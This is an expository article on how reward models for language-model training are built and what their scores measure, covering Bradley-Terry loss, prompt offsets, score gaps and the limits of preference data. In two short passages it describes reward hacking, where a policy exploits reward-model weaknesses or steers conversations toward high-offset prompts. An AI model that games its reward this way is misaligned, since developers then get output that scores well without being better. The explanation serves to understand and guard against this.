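# What learned reward models measure in preference-based training of language models

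## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt (the text a user gives to a language model) and a response (the text the language model returns) and outputs a single number, the score. Developers use these scores where no program can check whether an answer is good, usually in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and then a language model, called the policy, trains to produce responses that score highly. The method came to prominence with InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. In RLHF, however, developers have to learn the reward from data instead of taking it from fixed rules, as they could in a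 game.

### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026; not Lambert's book of the same title) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL answered with only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response, so it is labeled as chosen and Flan-T5-XXL's as rejected.

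The label records only the choice. GPT-4's response is correct, while the other is out of date, but it is also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. A reward model must infer from many such pairs which of these differences affected the choices.

PRISM mixes responses from different models. A developer training a policy would rather sample both responses from that policy or a close relative because, as Lambert explains, models have different writing habits and comparisons between familiar outputs are more useful in training. Paid annotators then compare the responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built one such dataset. Three to five people judged most pairs on a six-grade scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid.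 Raw agreement was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10% of tasks where even these differed widely, and excluded a further 22% of samples because their average grade was near zero, the midpoint of the scale. Agreement rose to 0.878 and 7,118 pairs remained. Much of the rise occurred because the filtering removed pairs on which people disagreed.

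Annotators may grade the strength of their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but training usually keeps only which response they preferred. Meta added the strength of the preference to the training loss for Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called its base model. The base model turns text into a long vector (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, 8,192 in LLaMA 70B), and its output layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces the output layer with a much smaller one that computes the score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Training then adjusts the new layer and the rest of the network together.

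Training also needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who presented it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

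σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.1 and the model predicts a 75% chance that the annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%.

The training loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.9, the loss is about 0.29 if the annotator chose A and about 1.39 if the annotator chose B. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model had assigned to the rejected response being preferred, which is 0.25 if the annotator chose A and 0.75 if the annotator chose B. This is logistic regression on score differences. Developers commonly make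 only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.9 would predict the same 75% and incur the same loss. A constant added to the score of every response to one prompt, called a prompt offset, therefore doesn't change the fit to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". It is also not obvious that the formula suits text, despite its popularity. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that the formula was developed around matches between players, while preference datasets contain only sparse comparisons among a limited number of prompt-response pairs. A chess player faces many opponents,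 but a response may be compared with only one other response, and never with a response to a different prompt.

### Comparisons, ratings and written verdicts

Annotators can compare responses or rate each one, for example out of ten. Comparisons are ordinal feedback, which gives only an order, while ratings are cardinal feedback, which also indicates how much better one response is than another. According to a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, ratings have this advantage but also calibration problems, because one annotator's seven may be another's five. Comparisons avoid the need for a shared scale. They are also easier to produce than example answers, since most people can pick the better of two poems without being able to write a good one.

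Ratings are also coarse. NVIDIA's annotators marked each response on a five-point scale before comparing the two, so Wang and colleagues could check how well the two kinds of feedback agreed. The difference in helpfulness marks had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference. But when two responses received the same mark, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons capture these finer differences, but they don't show how good either response is, since an annotator can prefer one response even when both are wrong.

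Some reward models train on ratings and learn to predict them, usually by minimising the squared error. Wang and colleagues trained rating-trained and Bradley-Terry models from the same base model on matched data. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures within-prompt accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The two types performed almost equally, with 93.0% for the best rating-trained model and 92.7% for the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. But their scores differ in range and meaning. A rating-trained model's scores stay roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". The scores of the team's strongest Bradley-Terry model, which they initialised from a rating-trained one, ran from −33.50 to 2.654 on the benchmark's responses and are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to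 the same prompt. A benchmark of paired comparisons does not measure this difference. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) similarly warns that researchers who look only at benchmark performance may overlook problems of calibration.

Another exception is the generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Wang and colleagues had found judges of this type weaker, at 90.0% or below on RewardBench, but their relative performance appears to depend on size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models with a single numerical output were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, while generative models improved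 substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

### Three uses of a score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more probable. Liu and colleagues write the aim as maximising

expected score − τ × KL(policy, starting model).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the policy can drift towards responses that score well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses but are no better, a failure known as reward hacking.

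In best-of-n sampling, the developer samples n responses to one prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no further training. It compares only responses to the same prompt, as the reward model's training did.

Developers also use scores to filter data. A developer with a large stock of responses to many prompts may keep only the highest-scoring ones as examples for later fine-tuning. This pooled selection compares scores across prompts, such as the score of a chemistry explanation with that of a limerick. A prompt offset cannot change which response best-of-n keeps, but it can change which prompts have responses that pass a threshold. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend rating-trained models for filtering by an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses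 to the same prompt. For reinforcement learning, they recommend Bradley-Terry models because they are the most accurate.

### Reward models in 2026

Reward models that output a single number are no longer as central as they were in InstructGPT. In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly train models with rewards that come from checking an answer against a known solution or running code against tests. For open-ended tasks, many now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A language model applies the criteria one by one, and a program combines the results into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the judging.

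Among developers that describe their methods publicly, the Chinese company DeepSeek has moved furthest from conventional reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it has replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, with the policy itself acting as the judge. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a combination of fixed rules, trained models that judge outcomes and generative reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) separates checkable tasks from the others, for which a generative judge estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts chat and safety in the same stage of "verifiable" rewards as mathematics and code. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), companies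 often document these practices only in part, so it is hard to tell how much weight each source of reward carries in commercial systems.

Developers who have moved away from the older design still use preference pairs. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* trains on them with a loss similar to the Bradley-Terry loss. NVIDIA moved to generative reward models because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they generalise better and lower the risk of reward hacking, but it still trains them largely on human comparisons. Even DeepSeek retains a small set of human annotations. What a model can learn from annotators' choices therefore matters for the newer judges too, although mathematical results about Bradley-Terry scores apply directly only where developers use that loss.

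### What a score is supposed to measure

Annotators cannot measure helpfulness directly, just as psychologists cannot directly measure intelligence or extraversion, so psychologists' vocabulary is useful here. A construct is the quality one wants to measure, such as helpfulness. An operational criterion is the concrete instruction or test that stands in for the construct when people collect labels, such as a guideline telling annotators which of two responses to prefer. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct its users take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the concept to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

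Nobody can observe a construct directly, so evidence for validity has to be indirect. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) summarises Cronbach and Meehl's approach: researchers use theory to predict what a measure should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be across settings. A helpfulness score, for example, should rise when a response solves the user's problem, not merely because the response is longer. Validity failures are common elsewhere in AI. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target.

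*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) applies this kind of check to preferences. People and language models answered questions using written plans, and each plan was rated by how accurately and quickly its users worked, with a statistical correction for differences in skill. The plans that people preferred, and those that reward models scored higher, were often not the ones that helped. This casts doubt on using judgments of which plan looks better as a measure of helpfulness in this case.

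For any reward model, we can ask whether its score is relative or absolute, and what the score measures. A score of 2.0 might mean that a response is good, or only that it beats another response to the same prompt that scored 0.9. The score might track helpfulness, the wording of an annotation guideline, or the length and tone that happened to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a score could measure verbosity on a consistent scale, or rank the answers to each prompt by their true helpfulness and still be useless for comparing answers to different prompts.

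## Proofs about what comparisons can determine

Whether a score is relative or absolute is partly a mathematical question. A few lines of algebra show which properties of the scores the Bradley-Terry loss fixes and which it leaves free.

### Prompt offsets

Take a reward model with scores r(x, A), and let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. A second reward model adds this function to every score:

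r′(x, A) = r(x, A) + c(x).

For two responses to the same prompt, the addition cancels:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The predictions and the loss depend only on this difference, so the two reward models have the same loss on every pair. The function c can take a different value for each prompt, such as 3 for one and −8 for another. Collecting more pairs does not help determine c, because c(x) cancels in each new pair too.

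Longer rankings cannot determine the prompt offset either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved the same result for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of any length. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the probability of choosing a response is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the responses that remain. Adding an offset c(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c(x)), so the offset cancels.

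The same problem arises in tournaments. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), match results determine all the contestants' strengths up to one shared constant if a chain of matches connects every contestant to every other. If two leagues never play each other, each has its own free constant, and the results cannot show which league is stronger. Standard preference data compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is like a separate, very small league.

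Unlike comparisons, ratings determine the offset for each prompt. A model trained by regression on ratings has a loss of (score − rating)² on each response. If its scores match the ratings exactly, adding c(x) to every score for prompt x raises the loss on each response from 0 to c(x)². More generally, the loss for a prompt is lowest at the offset where the errors average zero. This offset is still only as meaningful as the ratings, and annotators may apply the scale differently to different prompts.

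To see how much an offset can matter, suppose two prompts, X and Y, each have two responses with the following true qualities and scores.

| Response | True quality | Score | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse response to X | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Better response to X | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Worse response to Y | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Better response to Y | 9 | 1 | −8 |

The reward model scores the better response higher for both prompts, so its within-prompt accuracy is 100%. If annotators chose the better response in each pair, its Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313 per pair. A reward model that output the true qualities would have the same loss, because the score gap in each pair would also be 1.

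Suppose a developer pools the four responses and keeps the two with the highest scores. These are the two responses to X, which are the worst of the four. Their average quality is 1.5, compared with 8.5 for the best two and 5 for a random choice. Measuring squared error against true quality would reveal the problem, since the error averages 36.5 for these scores and would be 0 if the scores equalled the true qualities. A comparison across prompts would also reveal it. The better response to X scores 5 and the worse response to Y scores 0, so the reward model predicts a 99.3% chance that an annotator would prefer the response to X, although its quality is 2 and that of the response to Y is 8.

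### Why reinforcement learning can still work

A reward model with arbitrary offsets can still train a policy well. Write π(A) for the policy's probability of giving response A to a certain prompt, π₀(A) for the starting model's probability, and β for the strength of the drift penalty (the KL term in the earlier formula, where τ played this role). The aim for this prompt is to maximise

Σ π(A) r(A) − β Σ π(A) log[π(A) / π₀(A)],

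where the sums run over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard solution. Since r(A) equals β log exp(r(A)/β), the two sums combine into

−β Σ π(A) log[π(A) / (π₀(A) exp(r(A)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(A) exp(r(A)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(A) = π₀(A) exp(r(A)/β) / Z.

π* is a valid probability distribution, because dividing by Z makes its values sum to 1. The aim then becomes −β KL(π, π*) + β log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself: the starting policy times exp(score/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

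Adding an offset c(x) multiplies exp(r(A)/β) by exp(c(x)/β) for every response. It multiplies Z by the same factor, so the best policy does not change. In the example, the scores of 4 and 5 for prompt X and 0 and 1 for prompt Y lead to the same policies as the true qualities.

The gaps do affect the policy. For two responses,

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β).

If the starting model gives both responses the same probability and A scores 1.1 higher, the best policy gives A 75% of their combined probability at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the default in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, it gives A more than 99.99%. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can correct for the scale of the scores by adjusting β.

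Real policies do not reach this optimum, because a language model uses the same weights for all prompts and cannot set the probabilities for each one independently. An offset is still harmless, since it raises the expected score by the average of c(x) over the training prompts, which is the same for every policy. This argument requires that the policy cannot influence which prompts it receives. In a long conversation, the policy's earlier replies become part of later prompts, so it could gain reward by steering towards prompts with high offsets. The sizes of the gaps also matter more for a real policy. If improving the responses to one prompt makes those to another worse, the gaps determine which improvement training favors. An impossibility theorem limits what ordinal data can contribute to such trade-offs.

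An offset can also make training noisier. Policy-gradient algorithms multiply each sampled response's score by the gradient of its log-probability. Averaged over all responses, a constant c contributes

c × Σ π(A) ∇log π(A) = c × ∇ Σ π(A) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In a small sample the contributions rarely cancel exactly, and a large offset produces large random errors. Subtracting a typical score for the prompt reduces them. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work normalised rewards to a mean of zero for every prompt for this reason.

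Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this with the sampled responses themselves. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the means are 4.5 for X and 0.5 for Y. Subtracting them leaves −0.5 and +0.5 for both prompts, which removes the offset. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives −1 and +1. Scores of 0 and 10 would also become −1 and +1, as would scores of 0 and 0.01, so the division removes the scale and makes a trivial difference between two responses count as much as a large one.

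Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a response's score minus the mean score equals its average log-odds of beating another response to the same prompt, if the mean covers the responses that serve as opponents. The centred score therefore measures how a response compares with those opponents. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a system that compares several attempts at one software task, fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results and re-centres the scores after each fitting step, because only their relative values affect the reward.

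Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by treating β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] as the score. They prove that every set of reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets contains exactly one function of this form. DPO's scores therefore have a definite zero, which a response gets when the policy and the starting model give it the same probability. But this zero does not correspond to a fixed level of quality. If the starting model gives the two responses to each prompt in the example equal probability and β is 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 73%. The DPO scores are then 0.38 and −0.62 for both prompts, so the better response to X, with a quality of 2, gets the same score as the better response to Y, with a quality of 9.

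### What a score gap means

The loss constrains the gap in reward between two responses to the same prompt. If annotators prefer A to B with probability p, the best-fitting gap is log[p / (1 − p)], which is 1.1 for 75%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a gap is therefore inferred from how often annotators disagree.

Reading the gap as a difference in quality requires an assumption about why annotators disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out one version in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives this value plus a personal bias and chooses the response with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the biases for two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Under these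 assumptions, the gap equals the difference in true value.

The last condition is hard to meet. If annotators' biases vary twice as much on questions of literary style as on questions of arithmetic, the same difference in true value will produce half the gap on the style questions. An obvious but minor flaw can also produce a large gap, since nearly all annotators may reject an answer that differs from the other only in one misspelt word. Annotators may split evenly between two essays that argue opposite sides of a political question, which produces a gap of zero even if each annotator cares a great deal about the difference.

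The score gap inferred from a preference also depends on the assumed distribution of the biases. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap 4.2 times as large as a 75% preference under the logistic distribution, but only 3.4 times as large under the Gaussian distribution of the older Thurstone model. Log-odds stretch the differences between near-unanimous preferences, so raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to about 99.6% adds as much to its score as raising it from 50% to 73%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that training a policy to maximise such scores therefore rewards the small improvement as much as the large one, which may be undesirable.

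Preferences may also fail to fit any set of scores. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 75% to 25%, no scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Training therefore fits the scores so that their predictions are as close as possible, by this measure, to the true probabilities on the pairs the developer collected.

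In the cycle, if all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores. If A and C are never compared, the best fit puts A 1.1 above B and B 1.1 above C. It therefore predicts that 90% of annotators would prefer A to C, when 75% prefer C. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of which pairs were compared.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose that, for each prompt, one source supplies the chosen response and another independently supplies the rejected one. The score of a response is then, up to a prompt offset,

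log[probability of the response from the chosen source / probability from the rejected source].

Developers can create this situation deliberately, for example by labelling a strong model's responses as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. A response that the strong model is three times as likely as the weak model to produce scores log 3, or about 1.1. The formula fits the labels perfectly, but the score measures how typical a response is of the strong model rather than the weak one. If the strong model also uses more headings, responses with headings will tend to score higher, whether or not they help anyone.

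#### When every label agrees

The relation between gaps and disagreement assumes that the data show how often annotators disagree, but many datasets have only one label for each pair. If the label favours A, the loss is −log σ(gap), which is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximises the likelihood.

The same problem affects whole datasets. If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly notes that scaling up the reward lets a probabilistic preference model approach noiseless choices. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that a tournament has finite best-fitting scores only if, however one divides the contestants into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the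 other. With one comparison per prompt, the winner is undefeated, so this condition always fails. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the same failure in terms of probabilities, which can be exactly 0 or 1 in the best fit.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the gap between A and B is infinite, exp(gap/β) is infinite at any β, so the best policy never produces B, however large the developer makes the drift penalty. The fitted gap can be infinite even when annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. If a developer asks three annotators, all three will choose A about half the time, and the best-fitting gap will then be infinite.

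Reward models have finite gaps in practice because developers do not fit them perfectly. One safeguard is regularisation, a penalty on large scores or weights. If a developer adds (λ/2) × gap² to the loss for a single pair with one label, the gap that minimises the loss is about 1.6 at λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 at λ = 0.01. The annotator's choice is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of λ. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses a squared penalty of this kind when fitting its scores. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the gaps grow very large.

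Shared features also limit the gaps between scores. A reward model computes all scores with the same network, so what it learns from one pair changes its scores for others. Suppose 100 pairs, each for a different prompt, compare a response that includes a source with one that doesn't. If the response with the source wins 75 of these comparisons and the network can detect no other difference between the responses, the best-fitting gap is 1.1. The reward model can estimate the disagreement by combining similar pairs, even though no pair has more than one label. A network flexible enough to memorise each pair could still make the gaps larger.

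Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting helps explain why conventional RLHF withstands the problem better than DPO, which has no imperfectly fitted reward model to protect it. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. If annotators always prefer A to B and the two are equally common, A's chance of beating a randomly drawn response is 3/4 and B's is 1/4, counting a tie as half a win. The gap is 0.5 instead of infinity, and at β = 1 a policy that started with equal probabilities ends up choosing A 62% of the time.

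Another remedy is to collect evidence of how strong each preference is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, so ordinary RLHF has to infer its strength by generalising between comparisons. Their method also uses indirect signals of strength, such as how quickly an annotator chose, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. It ranks comparisons by this signal within groups where the signal is likely to mean the same thing, such as one annotator's choices, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. In simulations with known true values, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy. It still learns only from score differences, so it cannot determine a prompt offset if every comparison is between responses to the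 same prompt.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose the Pearson distance correlation, which measures whether a reward model gets the gaps between responses right, separately from their order. It correlates the absolute differences between the responses' true values with the absolute differences between their scores. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still do badly on this measure. Researchers cannot calculate it exactly for real responses because nobody knows their true values.

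### Order consistency

A developer who only wants to choose the better response does not need accurate gaps. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it scores the truly better of any two responses higher. If v(x, A) is the true value of a response, the condition for any two responses is

[r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, B)] × [v(x₁, A) − v(x₂, B)] > 0.

The scores can then be any increasing function of the true values. The prompts x₁ and x₂ may be different, so the condition is stricter than within-prompt accuracy. The four-response example satisfies the condition for both pairs within a prompt and violates it for all four pairs across prompts.

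True values cannot be observed, so Sun and colleagues use agreement with annotators instead. They assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in true value is larger. They prove that a reward model that agrees with almost all the annotations will, with high probability, also order most responses correctly by true value. The guarantee applies to pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. If every training pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the guarantee does not cover comparisons between responses to different prompts.

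Developers can also aim for order consistency without the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether annotators chose it, then using its log-odds as the score. Adding a prompt offset changes this classifier's loss, but the labels still reflect only how a response compared with others to the same prompt. In the example, each prompt has one winner and one loser, so the labels provide no basis for scoring the responses to Y higher than those to X.

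Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 experimental setups, which combined:

- six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning
- two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness
- three ways of choosing which responses to compare
- six levels of annotation noise, with error rates from 5% to 38%
- four amounts of data, from 5,000 to 40,000 annotations
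- three types of reward model: a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier built from decision trees
- five random seeds.

The experiments used existing reward models in place of human annotators and added noise to their labels. The new reward models were small and worked from fixed numerical representations of the text. Each one selected the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and an existing reward model graded the selections. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, possibly because the Bradley-Terry model has to predict the probability of each choice as well as the order, which Sun and colleagues describe as potentially a harder problem. The classifiers also lost less performance as the noise increased, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

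The researchers also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often hard to judge because they are similar in value. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, annotators would label only 67.5% of such pairs correctly. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. In the experiments, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses.

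Comparisons between responses to different prompts could in principle fix the offsets between those prompts' scores, but the experiments do not show whether this works with people. The simulated annotator already gave every response a number, so it could compare a tax explanation with a poem as easily as it could compare two poems. Human annotators might disagree about what such a comparison means. The test also selected only among responses to the same prompt, so it did not check whether scores were comparable across prompts.

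### From the loss to a trained network

The proofs describe all the scoring functions that fit the comparisons equally well. Training produces only one of them, and which one depends on the network's initial weights, its architecture and the training algorithm. A network also cannot have an independent offset for every prompt, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

A simple case shows how this could make scores more or less comparable. Suppose a reward model computes a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, and training changes only the weights. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. A feature that encodes only the topic of the prompt has the same value for both responses, so its weight does not change. If that weight is not zero, it adds an offset that the comparisons never correct.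 Now suppose another feature encodes whether a response is factually correct, in the same way for every prompt. If annotators prefer correct responses, its weight will rise, and correct responses to one prompt will tend to score above incorrect responses to another, even though no annotator compared them.

In a full reward model, training changes the features as well as the weights, so this division no longer holds exactly. The loss neither requires a network to learn a common scale nor prevents it from doing so. The size of the prompt offsets in a trained reward model therefore has to be measured, and researchers have done this for released models.

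## Proofs about trade-offs between prompts and between people

When a policy cannot improve its responses to every prompt at once, the score gaps determine how training trades quality on one prompt for quality on another. Disagreement among annotators creates a similar trade-off, because a single score for each response cannot match all of their preferences.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons of responses can always pick the most preferred of the models a developer could train. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, and each of these improvements is worth 0.2. Model A is far better overall, by 100 to 0.4, but annotators who compare the responses prompt by prompt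 prefer model B on two of the three prompts, so a method that counts wins selects model B.

The proof also covers every other method. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would collect identical labels however many pairs they compared. An algorithm that receives only these labels picks the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

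The missing information is the scale of the scores for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of scores rank all possible models identically exactly when

r′(x, A) = a × r(x, A) + c(x),

where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt. The offset c(x) can differ between prompts, as in the earlier results on offsets, but a cannot. Noiseless comparisons do not determine a common scale. If we divide the values of the responses to the medical prompt by 1,000, the correction is worth 0.1 and model B becomes the better model, yet every label stays the same.

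The theorem assumes that the preferences belong to a single developer, so the result does not depend on disagreement between people. It also assumes that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which imply that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the expected value of its responses. The algorithm must succeed for every set of feasible models. If a developer could choose the best response to each prompt separately, there would be no trade-off between prompts and comparisons would be enough.

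Real networks share weights between prompts, so some trade-offs are likely. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, and the loss on 27 of them ended up higher than at the start. This suggests trade-offs but doesn't prove them, since overfitting or noisy labels could also have raised the loss.

The theorem applies to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but not to all ordinal data. The question "Do you prefer model A or model B overall?" is also ordinal, and the answer would settle the example. Under the same axioms, enough comparisons between whole models would determine the scores up to the harmless changes above. These comparisons are hard to collect in practice. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that an annotator might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

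### How large the loss can be

Whitfill and Slocum show that an algorithm can choose the wrong model, but not how much worse that model can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) address that question in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained model as a set of circuits, which are ways of answering that it has already learned, such as replying directly or checking each step. They assume that further training changes only which circuit the model uses for which prompt. The model converts each prompt into an internal representation, and because there are far fewer representations than prompts, it has to treat many prompts alike. The annotator can compare any two circuits' responses to any prompt, without error and as often as the developer wants.

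Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained model achieves. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with this ideal data, for any pretrained model with m circuits and any training algorithm, there are true values for which the distortion grows at least in proportion to √m.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with 100 circuits and a model that cannot tell any prompts apart. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups, so that circuit 1 gives the best responses to group 1, circuit 2 to group 2, and so on. The trained model has to use the same mixture of circuits for every prompt, so it must use at least one of these ten circuits 10% of the time or less. Suppose this is circuit 7. The comparisons are consistent with the following values:

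- For prompts in group 7, the response from circuit 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing.
- For all other prompts, every response is worth about 0.01.

Always using circuit 7 would give an average value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The trained model achieves at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7. If the algorithm had used circuit 7 more, it would have had to use another circuit less, and the same argument would apply to that one.

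Whitfill and Slocum choose a convenient pair of models for their proof, while Zhao and colleagues start from any pretrained model and put a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound depends on a simplified account of training, in which models gain no new abilities and learn only when to use the ones they have. Both theorems concern the worst case, so neither shows how much a typical developer loses.

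Zhao and colleagues also describe the kind of circuit that comparisons tend to undervalue. The following numbers fit their example.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Circuit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Circuit 3 has the highest total value but never gives the best response. Its responses are slightly worse than circuit 1's on two prompts and much better on the third, so counting wins favours circuit 1.

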